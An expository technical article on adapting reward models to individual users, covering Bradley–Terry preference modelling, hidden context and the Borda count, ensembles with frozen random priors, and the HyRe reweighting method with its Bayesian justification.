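# Adapting reward models to individual users at test time by reweighting, fine-tuning or context

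## What a reward model trained on everyone misses about each person

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a number meant to track how much people would like the answer. Developers of AI assistants use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training stage in which a language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model replaces human judges because paying people to judge every answer would be too expensive. Developers usually train it on the pooled judgements of many people, so the same answer gets the same score whoever is asking. Personalisation methods try to correct this at test time, after the main training has ended, using only a few of each person's choices.

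The training data consist of preference pairs. A preference pair is two answers to one prompt, with a label that records which of them a person preferred. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, describe the usual design of the network. A large language model, the backbone, turns the prompt $x$ and the answer $y$ into a vector $e(x,y)$, and a small final layer, the head, turns that vector into a score $r(x,y)$. The Bradley–Terry model then converts the difference between two scores into a probability of preference:

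$$P(y^+ \text{ preferred to } y^-) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Equal scores give a predicted preference probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. Training minimises the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$ over all the pairs, where $y^+$ is the answer the person chose. For one pair, this loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.05 when the chosen answer leads by 3, and 3.05 when it trails by 3. The probability and the loss depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change them.

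Suppose a developer collects labels on pairs of answers that differ only in length, and 60% of the labels favour the short answer. If the reward model scores the short answer higher by a margin $m$, the average loss is $-0.6\log\sigma(m) - 0.4\log\sigma(-m)$. This is smallest when $\sigma(m) = 0.6$, so $m = \ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.405$. Another million labels in the same proportion would make this estimate more precise without changing its value.

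The standard measure of such a model is pairwise accuracy, the share of unseen preference pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher score. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) and other papers report their results this way. Random guessing scores 50%, and the size of the margin doesn't matter, so margins of 0.405 and 4.05 give the same accuracy. Since the fitted margin is positive, the model always picks the short answer, and its accuracy is 100% for a person who always wants short answers and 0% for a person who never does.

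### Two populations with the same labels

At least two kinds of population would give 60% of labels to the short answer. In a split population, 60% of people always choose the short answer and 40% always choose the long one. In a wavering population, each person chooses the short answer 60% of the time. The pooled labels match, so the fitted margin is 0.405 and the pairwise accuracy is 60% in both cases.

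Adaptation can help only in the split population, though, where a model that knew each person's taste would score 100%. In the wavering population, everyone chooses "short" with the same 60% probability, so always predicting "short" remains the best policy. Adapting to individuals there lowers accuracy. A model that takes one label from a person and predicts the same choice from then on is right with probability $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$. Taking the majority of five labels raises this only to about 54%.

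The Bradley–Terry formula can describe either one inconsistent person or a crowd of people with firm but differing tastes. *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (Lee, Williams and colleagues, 2024) points out that the same probability arises if one adds a random offset, drawn from a Gumbel distribution, to each option's score and always picks the option with the larger total. The formula describes the inconsistent person if the offsets are redrawn at every choice, and the crowd if they are drawn once per person. The paper uses the crowd reading to motivate adapting to individuals, but a good fit to pooled labels is not evidence for that reading.

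Telling the two populations apart requires several labels from the same person. A single label from a stranger favours the short answer with probability 0.6 in either population, so anonymous labels have the same distribution in both, however many are collected. Two labels from one person always agree in the split population but agree only 52% of the time in the wavering one. Five labels from one person separate the cases fairly well, because all five agree for everyone in the split population but for only about 9% of people in the wavering one.

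Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove the general version. They code the two choices as +1 and −1, take each person's average answer to a given question, and define persistent disagreement $\tau$ as the variance of that average across people. Anonymous labels determine the population's average answer but not $\tau$. Repeated labels from the same people do determine it, because $\tau/2$ equals the rate at which two different people disagree minus the rate at which one person disagrees with himself. In the length example, two strangers disagree 48% of the time in either population. A person disagrees with himself 0% of the time in the split population, so $\tau = 0.96$, and 48% of the time in the wavering one, so $\tau = 0$. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) similarly shows that, without information on who gave which label, no estimator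 that minimises an average loss over the data can reliably recover how much the reward difference between two answers varies from user to user. Ordinary reward-model training is one such estimator.

Adaptation may not improve accuracy even when $\tau$ is large. Suppose 20% of people always want the short answer, while the other 80% have no preference and toss a fair coin because the form requires a choice. The pooled labels again favor the short answer 60% of the time. Repeated labels would reveal some persistent disagreement ($\tau = 0.16$), yet a perfectly adapted model would still score only 60%. The pooled model already predicts the 20% correctly, and no model can predict the coin tosses. Adaptation raises accuracy only for people who usually choose the opposite of the majority. Saravanan and colleagues show that letting people abstain exposes this kind of indifference, which a forced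 choice hides. Their experiments confirm the mathematics, but they use synthetic data built to match the proofs, so they don't show what real annotators are like.

The theorem concerns one person answering the same question twice, but in practice the user of a personalised assistant makes choices on different prompts. Those choices can stand in for repeated answers only to the extent that the pairs share some feature, such as length, for which the user's preference stays the same. Every method that adapts from a few examples relies on such shared features.

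In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared answers to queries from their own ChatGPT histories. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68.0%. The rate was 73.9% when their first judgement was "much better" and 58.6% when it was "slightly better".

So these people fall somewhere between the split population and the wavering one. If a person's two answers are independent draws from a stable tendency, 68% agreement implies that even a perfect model of everyone's tendencies would predict at most about 80% of such choices correctly. This estimate is very uncertain because the study had only ten people. It also counted a later "about the same" as a failure to repeat, which makes people look less consistent than counting only outright reversals would. Still, the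 estimate is a reason not to aim for 100% with a personalised reward model.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues from decades of survey research that people often answer questions they have no opinion on, or form one on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. In tests on two datasets of human feedback, removing the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The position paper grants that people probably do hold stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. This problem should be worst on contested, value-laden questions, where personalisation also looks most attractive.

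Consistency is also a limited test. Ghafouri and colleagues note that one annotator may read "helpful" as "informative" and another as "emotionally supportive", and each may do so consistently. A reward model could become more accurate by learning both habits, but it would then have learned how two people interpret a questionnaire, which may not be what they want from an assistant.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

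With only two kinds of answer, pooled training favours the majority's preference, but with three or more it may not. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies "hidden context", meaning anything that influences a label but is absent from the reward model's input, such as the identity of the person choosing. In its example, a college-admissions chatbot has mostly well-off users, most of whom would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on their pooled feedback teaches the chatbot to leave the grant out, which benefits most users slightly but greatly harms the students who depend on it.

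Their main theorem shows how pooled training combines such people's preferences. Given unlimited labels, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and freedom to assign any score to any answer, a model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss ranks answers exactly by Borda count. An answer's Borda count is its average probability of winning a comparison against the available answers, where a comparison with itself counts as one half. The name comes from a voting rule that ranks candidates in an equivalent way.

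The reason is visible in the condition for a minimum. Leaving aside the small penalty on large scores that the theorem also allows for, the loss is lowest when, for every answer $a$,

$$\sum_{c \neq a} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(c)\big) = \sum_{c \neq a} p(a,c),$$

where $p(a,c)$ is the observed share of people who choose $a$ over $c$. The left side is the answer's total of predicted wins and the right side its total of actual wins. Raising an answer's score raises its predicted wins, so the answer with more actual wins must end up with the higher score. The fit reproduces each answer's total and, where the individual contests refuse to line up with one set of scores, gets some of them wrong.

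Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this can reverse the ranking by average utility, using a case with three answers. Their utilities divide the population into three groups:

| Answer | Utility to 60% of people | Utility to 30% | Utility to 10% | Average utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 0.57 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.33 |

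Answer A has by far the highest average utility. It also wins every head-to-head vote, since 60% of people prefer it to B and 60% prefer it to C. But 90% of people prefer B to C, which lifts B's Borda count above A's, so the trained reward model ranks B first. Minimizing the training loss gives scores of about 1.17 for B, 1.03 for A and 0 for C, so the pooled model predicts that 54% of people prefer B to A. The true share is 40%, so the model does worse on that pair than a coin flip would.

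Siththaranjan and colleagues show that no training procedure can, in general, recover average utility from choices alone, because a choice doesn't show how much the chooser cares. For example, say answer A is worth 0 to everybody. If B is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the rest, its average is 1, so it is better than A. If B is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, its average is −1, so it is worse. The labels split evenly in both cases. The pooled ranking does match the average-utility ranking when the hidden influences are independent and have the same well-behaved distribution for every answer. The two rankings risk diverging when answers that divide people sharply are compared with answers that most people find tolerable.

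Average utility is a debatable target. It assumes that one person's 10 and another's 3 lie on a common scale, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that deferring to whoever feels most strongly could be dangerous. Adapting to the individual avoids much of this dispute, because once a person's group is known, the model only has to rank answers for that person, without weighing the strength of their preferences against anyone else's. In the table, giving each group its favourite answer yields an average utility of 7.1, compared with 6.0 for giving everyone A and 2.8 for giving everyone B.

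Hidden context can also be the standard behind a label, rather than the person who gave it. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a dataset in which some labels recorded which answer was more helpful and others which was more harmless, with no sign in the input of which standard applied. They had a language model relabel half the data so that the standard could not be inferred from the prompt. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts written to trick an assistant into harmful answers. The model trained on both kinds of label scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25.1% of these prompts. A model trained on the harmlessness labels alone did so for only 3.7%, but its accuracy on helpfulness was 49.5%, no better than chance. These were 7-billion-parameter models from 2023 and the exact rates are dated, but the mechanism does not depend on model size. The result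 also means that methods for adapting a reward model to a person can work equally well for adapting it to a purpose.

### How far people differ

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest recent measurement. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday chatbot prompts from a pool of 60 and chose among four answers to each. Three answers were hand-curated, one for each end of a value dimension and one balanced between them. The fourth was the default output of a language model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

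Most of the prompts concerned two dimensions that political scientists derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from security and survival to self-expression. Zhang and colleagues scored each choice of a curated answer as 0, 0.5 or 1 and averaged each person's scores. In every country the averages clustered around the middle, but a substantial proportion of people fell clearly into each of the four corners. A person's country would therefore be a poor guide to their individual preferences.

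It is harder to say how much of that spread reflects lasting differences between people. About 14 of each participant's 20 prompts bore on the two dimensions combined, so each score averages only a handful of choices, and people who chose inconsistently would also produce some spread. Stable values surely explain part of it. But a survey that finds differences in people's choices doesn't establish that a model could predict them, and Eldagla and colleagues found no reliable gain from fitting individual terms on either PRISM or Community Alignment, two datasets of real people's choices.

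Zhang and colleagues also gave the same prompts to 21 language models. In English, the models' answers fell almost entirely in the secular and self-expressive corner. Only 41% of people matched or exceeded the models' lowest scores on both dimensions. This matters for training data because developers usually sample the answers in a preference pair from such models. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four answers to a prompt in the ordinary way, in 60% to 80% of cases none of the four expressed traditional values, or none expressed survival values. A grieving person who would have liked a reply that drew on their faith cannot show that preference by choosing among four secular replies. Such preferences are lost before any pooling, and no adaptation method can recover them from pairs in which the relevant feature never varies.

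Where the pairs do vary, a method can use an adaptation set, the few labelled preference pairs from one user. Reweighting keeps a collection of candidate scoring functions and uses the adaptation set to choose each one's weight in that user's score. Fine-tuning updates the model's parameters with further gradient steps on the user's pairs. Long-context conditioning leaves the parameters unchanged and adds the user's past choices to the model's input, alongside the prompt and the answer to be scored.

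## Training one network to hold many scoring functions

Reweighting can change a prediction only if the candidate scoring functions disagree about it. If all of them rank answer A above answer B, every weighted average of their scores does too. So training has to produce functions that fit the pooled labels equally well but differ on the pairs a new user will see.

Hypothesis reweighting (HyRe), which Lee and colleagues first posted in December 2024 and revised for publication in 2026, uses 100 heads on one backbone as its scoring functions. The developer trains all the heads together on the same preference pairs, without knowing who gave which label, and later gives more weight to the heads that agree with a user's adaptation set.

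Getting 100 scoring functions from separate reward models, each with a 2-billion-parameter backbone, would mean storing and running 200 billion parameters. With a shared backbone, the step that takes the most compute, turning a prompt and an answer into the vector $e(x,y)$, happens once per answer, and every head uses the result. But heads that use the same vector and are trained on the same labels tend to converge to the same scoring function, even on inputs unlike the training data. Lee and colleagues call this ensemble collapse.

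### A frozen random part in every head

To prevent collapse, they make each head the sum of two small networks:

$$r_k(x,y) = \beta\, p_k\big(e(x,y)\big) + g_k\big(e(x,y)\big), \qquad k = 1, \dots, 100.$$

The prior network $p$ has fixed random parameters. Only $g$, which has the same shape, is trained. The prior scale $\beta$ sets the size of the random part. Lee and colleagues omit $\beta$ from their formula, which is equivalent to setting $\beta = 1$, but they also report the effect of varying the scale. Training minimises the sum of the heads' ordinary losses, so each head must fit the labels on its own. Nothing in the loss encourages the heads to differ. Lee and colleagues call this design the shared-base ensemble.

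A small example shows why the random part survives. Suppose answers can differ in length and in formality, but the two answers in each training pair differ only in length. Let a head be a weighted sum of these features, with random prior weights $a_k$ on shortness and $b_k$ on formality, and trained weights $u_k$ and $v_k$ that start at zero. The lead of one answer over the other is then

$$(\beta a_k + u_k)\,\Delta_{\text{short}} + (\beta b_k + v_k)\,\Delta_{\text{formal}},$$

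where each $\Delta$ is the difference between the answers on that feature. If 60% of the labels favour the short answer, training brings every head's total weight on shortness to 0.405, the margin that an ordinary reward model would learn. With $\beta = 1$, a head with $a_k = -1$ learns $u_k = 1.405$, and a head with $a_k = 0.5$ learns $u_k = -0.095$. Formality never varies in the training pairs, so the gradient for $v_k$ is always zero and the head keeps its random weight $b_k$. The result is 100 heads that agree about length and have 100 random leanings on formality. A user who picks the formal answer a few times can then shift the weight towards heads with a positive $b_k$.

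Frozen priors come from research on exploration in reinforcement learning. In *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer argue that ensemble members with enough capacity will agree wherever there is data, and that elsewhere their predictions depend on the priors and on how the trained networks generalise. *Pretrained Joint Predictions for Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization of Molecular Designs* (2025) gives the same reason for using frozen priors.

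Random starting weights could replace the frozen priors in the example above, since $v_k$ could start at a random value and would stay there. But in a deep network the starting weights also affect how training proceeds, and a penalty on large weights would gradually erase them. Osband and colleagues compared the two approaches on games in which an agent earns a reward only after up to 60 correct moves in a row, so random play almost never finds it. An ensemble that pulled each network back towards its random starting weights gained little or nothing from the pull. Only the ensemble with frozen priors succeeded on the larger games. The researchers hypothesize that this is because a penalty on a large network's weights has little control over its outputs.

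The prior scale $\beta$ needs tuning. Suppose an unseen pair has a short, formal answer and a long, informal one, and head $k$'s score for the first minus its score for the second is $0.405 + \beta b_k$. If the $b_k$ come from a standard normal distribution, nearly all heads prefer the short, formal answer at $\beta = 0.1$, about 66% prefer it at $\beta = 1$, and about 54% at $\beta = 4$. A very small scale therefore leaves the heads too similar to choose between, much as collapse does, and a very large one makes the prior outweigh what the heads learned from the labels.

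Each of the two networks has one hidden layer of 128 units. Lee and colleagues report that 100 heads add 550,000 parameters in total, or 0.03% of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma backbone. This total implies that the heads share their hidden layers. Gemma-2B produces a vector with 2,048 entries, so a single network with 128 hidden units and 100 outputs has 275,172 parameters, and the prior and trained networks together have 550,344. Giving every head its own pair of networks would require about 52 million. With shared hidden layers, each head has only 129 trainable parameters of its own (128 weights and a constant), and the trained parts of all 100 heads are different mixtures of the same 128 learned features.

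### The epinet

Lee and colleagues also tried a second architecture, the epinet, from Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Epistemic Neural Networks*. The epinet has no fixed list of heads. It takes a random vector $z$, called the epistemic index, as an extra input, and each value of $z$ gives a different scoring function:

$$f(x,z) = \underbrace{\mu(x)}_{\text{base network}} + \underbrace{\sigma^L\big(\phi(x), z\big)}_{\text{trained}} + \underbrace{v\,\sigma^P\big(\phi(x), z\big)}_{\text{frozen prior}}, \qquad z \sim N(0, I).$$

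Here $x$ is the whole input, $\phi(x)$ is the features computed by the base network, and $v$ is the prior scale, which Lee and colleagues write out explicitly. The trained part is $\sigma^L(\phi,z) = \text{mlp}([\phi,z])^\top z$. For a model with a single output, a small network takes the features and $z$ and returns a vector of the same length as $z$. The dot product of that vector with $z$ is the correction to the base score. In the original design, the epinet's gradients don't flow back into the base network, so a developer can add an epinet to a finished model. To get an ensemble, Lee and colleagues draw many values of $z$, which has 10 dimensions in their default setting, and treat each one as a head. Their reward-model experiments use the shared-base ensemble.

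Osband and colleagues tested the epinet on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They added it to a trained image classifier and compared the result with an ensemble of 100 separately trained classifiers. The epinet hardly changed classification error but gave much better joint predictions, which are probabilities for several labels taken together. The combined model had fewer parameters than two of the ensemble's classifiers.

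### Penalties that push heads apart

A developer could also fight collapse directly, by adding a term to the loss that is smallest when the heads differ. *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2022) does this with the heads' gradients, favouring heads whose gradients point in different directions. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2023), which shares its first author with HyRe, uses the mutual information between the heads' predictions on inputs from outside the training distribution. Mutual information measures how much one head's prediction reveals about another's. (The HyRe appendix describes the earlier method as maximising this quantity, which is presumably a slip, since heads that copy one another have high mutual information.)

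Lee and colleagues preferred frozen random priors to a penalty that rewards heads for disagreeing, because such a penalty can outweigh the labels and produce heads that are diverse but inaccurate. Their argument is plausible, since the penalty rewards two heads as much for disagreeing about whether code is correct as for disagreeing about its tone. A frozen prior adds no such reward, and the trained network can cancel the prior wherever it conflicts with the labels. But the evidence is thin, because the appendix refers only to "early experiments" and gives no figures.

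The heads' accuracies also suggest that random priors have a milder form of the same problem. Lee and colleagues measured each head on subsets of RewardBench, a suite of preference datasets for testing reward models. The average head disagreed with the full ensemble on 19% of pairs. In the average subset, the gap between the most and least accurate heads was 73 percentage points. On one set of mathematics problems it was 96.6 points, so at least one head chose the wrong solution at least 96.6% of the time. In each of six programming languages, some head preferred the wrong code on more than three-quarters of pairs. Such heads presumably track a feature, such as style, that happens to correlate with wrong answers. It is hard to describe them as anyone's reasonable preference, though they do no harm if fitting to the adaptation set removes their weight.

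### Do the heads correspond to people?

Lee and colleagues describe the ensemble as capturing "several plausible interpretations of the training data". This is true in a weak sense, because many functions fit equally well wherever the data don't determine the score. Their stronger hypothesis is that a diverse ensemble can learn sharp "annotator" functions from aggregate data, so that adapting to a user means finding the head that best describes that user.

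They motivate this with the crowd reading of the Bradley–Terry model, in which each person keeps one fixed set of random offsets to the shared scores. But the equivalence with Bradley–Terry requires the offsets for different answers to be independent. If people's offsets were independent, someone's choices among ten answers would reveal nothing about their choice between two new ones, and no method could personalise from a few examples. The formula leaves out the shared features, such as length or tone, that would relate one offset to another.

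Lee and colleagues tested the hypothesis with synthetic labellers. Each input is a point $(x_1, x_2)$ in the unit square, and a labeller answers "yes" when $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 > 0$, with $w_1$ and $w_2$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. Different labellers therefore have different straight boundaries between "yes" and "no". They trained a diverse ensemble on the conflicting labels. The average of the heads matched the average labeller, while individual heads had sharp and distinct boundaries. Making the ensemble more diverse raised the best head's agreement with a labeller not used in training, and the ensemble adapted quickly to new boundaries.

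However, random priors could produce most of this without the labels. For every labeller with weights $(w_1, w_2)$, an equally likely one has weights $(-w_1, -w_2)$ and gives the opposite answer everywhere. With many labellers, the pooled labels are therefore 50% "yes" at every point, as if everyone tossed coins, and no individual boundary can be recovered from them. (A small group of labellers would leave some pattern, because chance would favour one answer in each region.) Yet 100 untrained linear scorers with random weights would on average include one whose boundary lies within 2 degrees of any new labeller's. The sharpness of the heads is also weak evidence that the labels contribute, since Lee and colleagues report that increasing the prior scale makes the boundaries sharper. Training a second ensemble on coin-toss labels and comparing how well the two adapt would show how much the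 real labels contribute.

The theory behind the epinet also counts against the annotator reading. Osband and colleagues introduce it with a drawing that a network classifies as a rabbit or a duck with probability 50% each. If the network has seen too little data, different values of $z$ should give different answers. If people are really split over the drawing, every value of $z$ should give 50%, because more data would not change the prediction for a random person. On this account, variation between heads represents ignorance about the pooled population, and the heads should agree even when people have a lasting disagreement.

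Similarly, in the length example, every head ends up with a weight of 0.405 on shortness, whether 40% of people always want long answers or everyone wants them 40% of the time. No head prefers long answers, so no weighting of the heads can serve people who do. In practice, imperfect fitting will leave some spread between the heads, even on length. But the logistic loss curves most sharply where the labels are evenly split, so training pulls the heads together most strongly on contested features.

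The ensemble may even understate ordinary statistical uncertainty on such features. Osband and colleagues proved in 2018 that, for a linear model with Gaussian noise, frozen priors reproduce exact Bayesian uncertainty, but only if each member also trains on its own randomly perturbed copy of the labels. Lee and colleagues' loss does not include this perturbation. Suppose the members estimate a single number from 99 noisy observations, with a variance of 1 for both the noise and the prior. The correct posterior standard deviation is 0.1, but the estimates of members trained on the same unperturbed labels have a standard deviation of only 0.01. For noisy labels, the epinet paper likewise recommends that each member skip a random part of the data. If each member instead skipped all the labels from randomly chosen people, the ensemble would reflect differences between people, but this would require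 knowing who gave each label.

Without identities, the pooled labels also don't show which judgements came from the same person. Suppose 60% of labels favour short answers, 60% favour formal ones, each pair varies only one of the two features, and each person always chooses the same way on a given feature. The share of people who want answers both short and formal could then be anywhere from 20% to 60%. An ensemble might contain a head for every combination of tastes, but the data wouldn't show which combinations are common.

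Lee and colleagues trained the heads of their reward models on UltraFeedback, whose preference labels come from ratings by GPT-4, so the data contained no differences between human annotators for the heads to learn. The backbone came from an existing reward model and may have learned human preferences earlier, but all 100 heads share it. The differences between the heads must therefore come mainly from the random priors, along with the random starting weights and incomplete training.

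Random heads can still be useful. If the backbone's vector contains information about formality, a random head can favour formal responses, and a user's choices can identify the heads that match their taste. But the synthetic test makes this look easier than it is, because it has only two dimensions. If a user's taste were a random direction in a space of 128 equally important features, the closest of 100 random directions would typically be about 77 degrees away. A linear scorer using that direction would agree with the user on only about 57% of pairs, compared with 99% in two dimensions. Real tastes probably vary along far fewer than 128 directions, and a weighted mixture of heads can match a user's taste more closely than any single head.

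## Reweighting the heads from a few of the user's choices

HyRe builds a mixture of heads for each user by counting mistakes. At the start, each of the $K$ heads has a weight of $1/K$. The network scores both answers in every pair of the adaptation set once, and a head makes an error when it gives the higher score to the answer the user rejected. If head $k$ makes $L_k$ errors, Lee and colleagues set its new weight to

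$$w_k = \frac{e^{-L_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{-L_j}}.$$

The personalised reward for any new answer is then the weighted sum of the heads' scores, $r_w(x,y) = \sum_k w_k\, r_k(x,y)$. The heads and the backbone stay fixed.

Suppose an ensemble's four heads make 0, 1, 2 and 4 errors on a user's five labelled pairs. The values of $e^{-L_k}$ are 1, 0.368, 0.135 and 0.018. Dividing each by their sum, 1.52, gives weights of about 0.66, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.01.

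Each error multiplies a head's weight by $e^{-1}$, or 0.37, relative to any head that got the same pair right. The order of the labels therefore makes no difference, and the developer can add a sixth label just by scoring one more pair and updating the counts. With 100 heads, the record of a user's taste is 100 small integers. But old choices count as much as new ones, so someone whose taste has changed must make enough new choices to outweigh the old ones.

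The update ignores how far apart a head scores the two answers, but the weighted sum doesn't, so a head with more extreme scores can outweigh a head with a higher weight. Suppose that on a new pair the head with no errors scores answer A higher by 0.5, the head with one error scores answer B higher by 2, and the other two score the answers equally. The first head has about two-thirds of the weight, but the mixture still scores B higher by about 0.15, because $0.24 \times 2$ is more than $0.66 \times 0.5$.

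### How far a few labels can move the weights

With 100 heads, the weights move more slowly than the four-head example suggests. If one head makes no errors and the other 99 make two each, the perfect head's weight is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 99e^{-2}} \approx 0.07.$$

That is seven times its starting weight, but the other heads still hold 93% of the total. A head with $d$ fewer errors than each of the others has a weight of $1/(1+99e^{-d})$, which reaches one half when $d = \ln 99 \approx 4.6$. Since errors are whole numbers, the head needs five fewer than the others, which gives it 60% of the weight; four fewer gives it only 36%. With five labelled pairs, a head could reach half the weight only if it got all five right and at least 71 of the other 99 heads got all five wrong.

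Reweighting takes more labels when the heads are more realistic. If the other 99 heads err independently on half of all pairs, a perfect head needs about 12 labelled pairs to get half the weight. If they err on 20% of pairs, it needs about 34.

The update can still be quick when many heads match the user's taste. Suppose 10 of the 100 heads score informal answers higher, 90 score formal ones higher, and the answers in every labelled pair differ only in formality. The 10 informal heads start with 10% of the weight. Two informal choices raise their share to 45%, and three raise it to 69%. The number of choices needed depends on the logarithm of the ratio between the two groups' sizes, here $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$. So HyRe can adapt from a handful of labels when several heads already match the user's taste, but it needs more to single out a rare head.

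### Generalised Bayesian updating

Lee and colleagues justify the exponential formula as a form of Bayesian inference. Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of each hypothesis by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the data, so it needs a probability model of how the data arise. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2016), in *A general framework for updating belief distributions*, propose an update for analysts who have no such model but can state how badly each hypothesis fits an observation. Someone who wants to learn a population's median, for example, can use the distance $|\theta - x|$ between a candidate median $\theta$ and an observation $x$, without describing the shape of the whole population. Given starting weights $\pi(\theta)$ and a loss $l(\theta,x)$, the new weights are

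$$\pi(\theta \mid x) \propto e^{-l(\theta,x)}\,\pi(\theta).$$

If the loss is minus the logarithm of the data's probability, this is Bayes' rule again. In HyRe, the hypotheses are the heads, the starting weights are all $1/K$, and the loss is the error count.

The formula is the solution to a trade-off. Among all possible weights, it picks the ones that minimise

$$\sum_k w_k L_k + \sum_k w_k \ln\frac{w_k}{\pi_k}.$$

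The left-hand sum is the average number of errors under the new weights. The right-hand sum, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a penalty for moving away from the starting weights. In the four-head example, keeping equal weights gives 1.75 errors and no penalty, for a total of 1.75. Putting all the weight on the perfect head gives no errors and a penalty of $\ln 4 = 1.39$. The HyRe weights give 0.47 errors and a penalty of 0.50, and no other weights have a total lower than their 0.97.

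Bissiri and colleagues also derive the formula from a list of requirements. The main one is coherence, which means that updating on one batch of data and then on another must give the same result as updating on both at once. Discarding some hypotheses before the update must also give the same result as discarding them afterward. A higher loss must lower a hypothesis's weight. A loss that is equal for all hypotheses must leave the weights unchanged, and adding the same constant to every loss must not change them either. Bissiri and colleagues prove that these requirements lead to the exponential form when there are three hypotheses, and describe the extension to any countable set as straightforward.

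### Is HyRe the only coherent update?

Lee and colleagues cite this result to support their claim that HyRe is the "unique coherent way" to update an ensemble's weights from a loss. The claim is right about the exponential shape, as a simplified argument shows. Let $g(d)$ be the factor by which the update changes the odds between two heads when one has $d$ more loss than the other. Coherence requires $g(d_1 + d_2) = g(d_1)\,g(d_2)$, because updating on two batches in turn must have the same effect as updating on both at once. The only decreasing functions that satisfy this are $g(d) = e^{-\eta d}$ for some positive number $\eta$.

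But the requirements don't determine $\eta$, the scale of the loss, so setting $\eta = 1$ is a separate choice that the theorem can't justify. Weights proportional to $e^{-2L_k}$ and weights proportional to $e^{-L_k/2}$ both satisfy every requirement. In the four-head example, the perfect head would hold 87% of the weight with $\eta = 2$ and 47% with $\eta = 0.5$.

Bissiri and colleagues make the same point and devote a section to ways of choosing the scale. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018) also stresses that the analyst must calibrate the loss against the prior. One suggested method matches the loss the analyst expects from the data to the loss the prior implies. This method fails for HyRe, whose starting weights are all equal. A flat prior implies a loss of zero, so the method sets $\eta = 0$ and the weights never change. Bissiri and colleagues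 advise against using it with a flat prior.

Another of their suggestions, which fits this setting better, is to have the analyst say how far a single observation should shift the odds between two hypotheses, which determines $\eta$ everywhere. For HyRe, $\eta = 1$ means that one error should cut a head's odds by a factor of 2.7. Cross-validation is also an option, but a developer would have to run it on earlier users' data, because a new user's five pairs are too few to tune $\eta$.

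The trade-off derivation rests on further assumptions. According to *Valid belief updates for prequentially additive loss functions arising in Semi-Modular Inference* (2022), coherence singles out the Kullback–Leibler penalty only within a particular family of penalties, and only if losses add up across observations. In *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, McAlinn and Takanashi (2026) obtain the same penalty by also requiring separability, which means that solving two unrelated parts of a problem together must give the same answer as solving them apart. Where no such division is credible, they regard the penalty as a modelling choice. A list of 100 heads has no obvious division of this kind, so the batch-by-batch argument supports HyRe better.

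The requirements also don't specify a loss. They apply equally to error counts, the usual logistic loss and a loss that counts only errors about tone, and these losses can give very different weights.

### The noise rate hidden in the formula

McAlinn and Takanashi also give a test for whether a loss-based update is equivalent to ordinary Bayesian updating. The test sums $e^{-\eta l}$ over all the data that could have occurred, separately for each hypothesis. If the total is the same for every hypothesis, the update is Bayes' rule for some probability model. Otherwise, the resulting weights give a rule for choosing among the hypotheses but do not represent beliefs about which is true.

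HyRe's error count passes this test because every head matches one of a preference pair's two possible labels and misses the other. A match contributes a factor of 1 and a miss contributes $e^{-1}$, so the total is always $1 + e^{-1} \approx 1.37$. Dividing by this total turns the two factors into probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. HyRe's weights are therefore exactly what Bayes' rule gives for a user who agrees with one of the heads but gives the opposite label on a random 27% of pairs.

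Choosing $\eta$ therefore amounts to choosing the noise rate $1/(1+e^{\eta})$. The default of 27% is not absurd for people. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants repeated 68% of their choices three days later, which corresponds to a noise rate of 20% if every choice is equally noisy. The rate set by $\eta$ should be somewhat higher than the user's own noise rate, because it also covers pairs on which even the best head misjudges the user.

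The error count and the logistic loss both correspond to probability models of the user's labels, so the contrast that Lee and colleagues draw between their method and "likelihood-based updates" is better read as a difference in assumptions about label noise. The error count assumes the same noise rate on every pair, while the logistic loss uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which a user is very unlikely to prefer a response that scores far below the other.

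Under the error-count model, though, Bayes' rule would predict a new choice by a weighted vote, which ignores how far apart each head scores the two responses. HyRe instead adds up the heads' weighted scores. In the earlier four-head example, the vote favors A, but the sum favors B. The Bayesian justification therefore applies only to how HyRe sets the weights.

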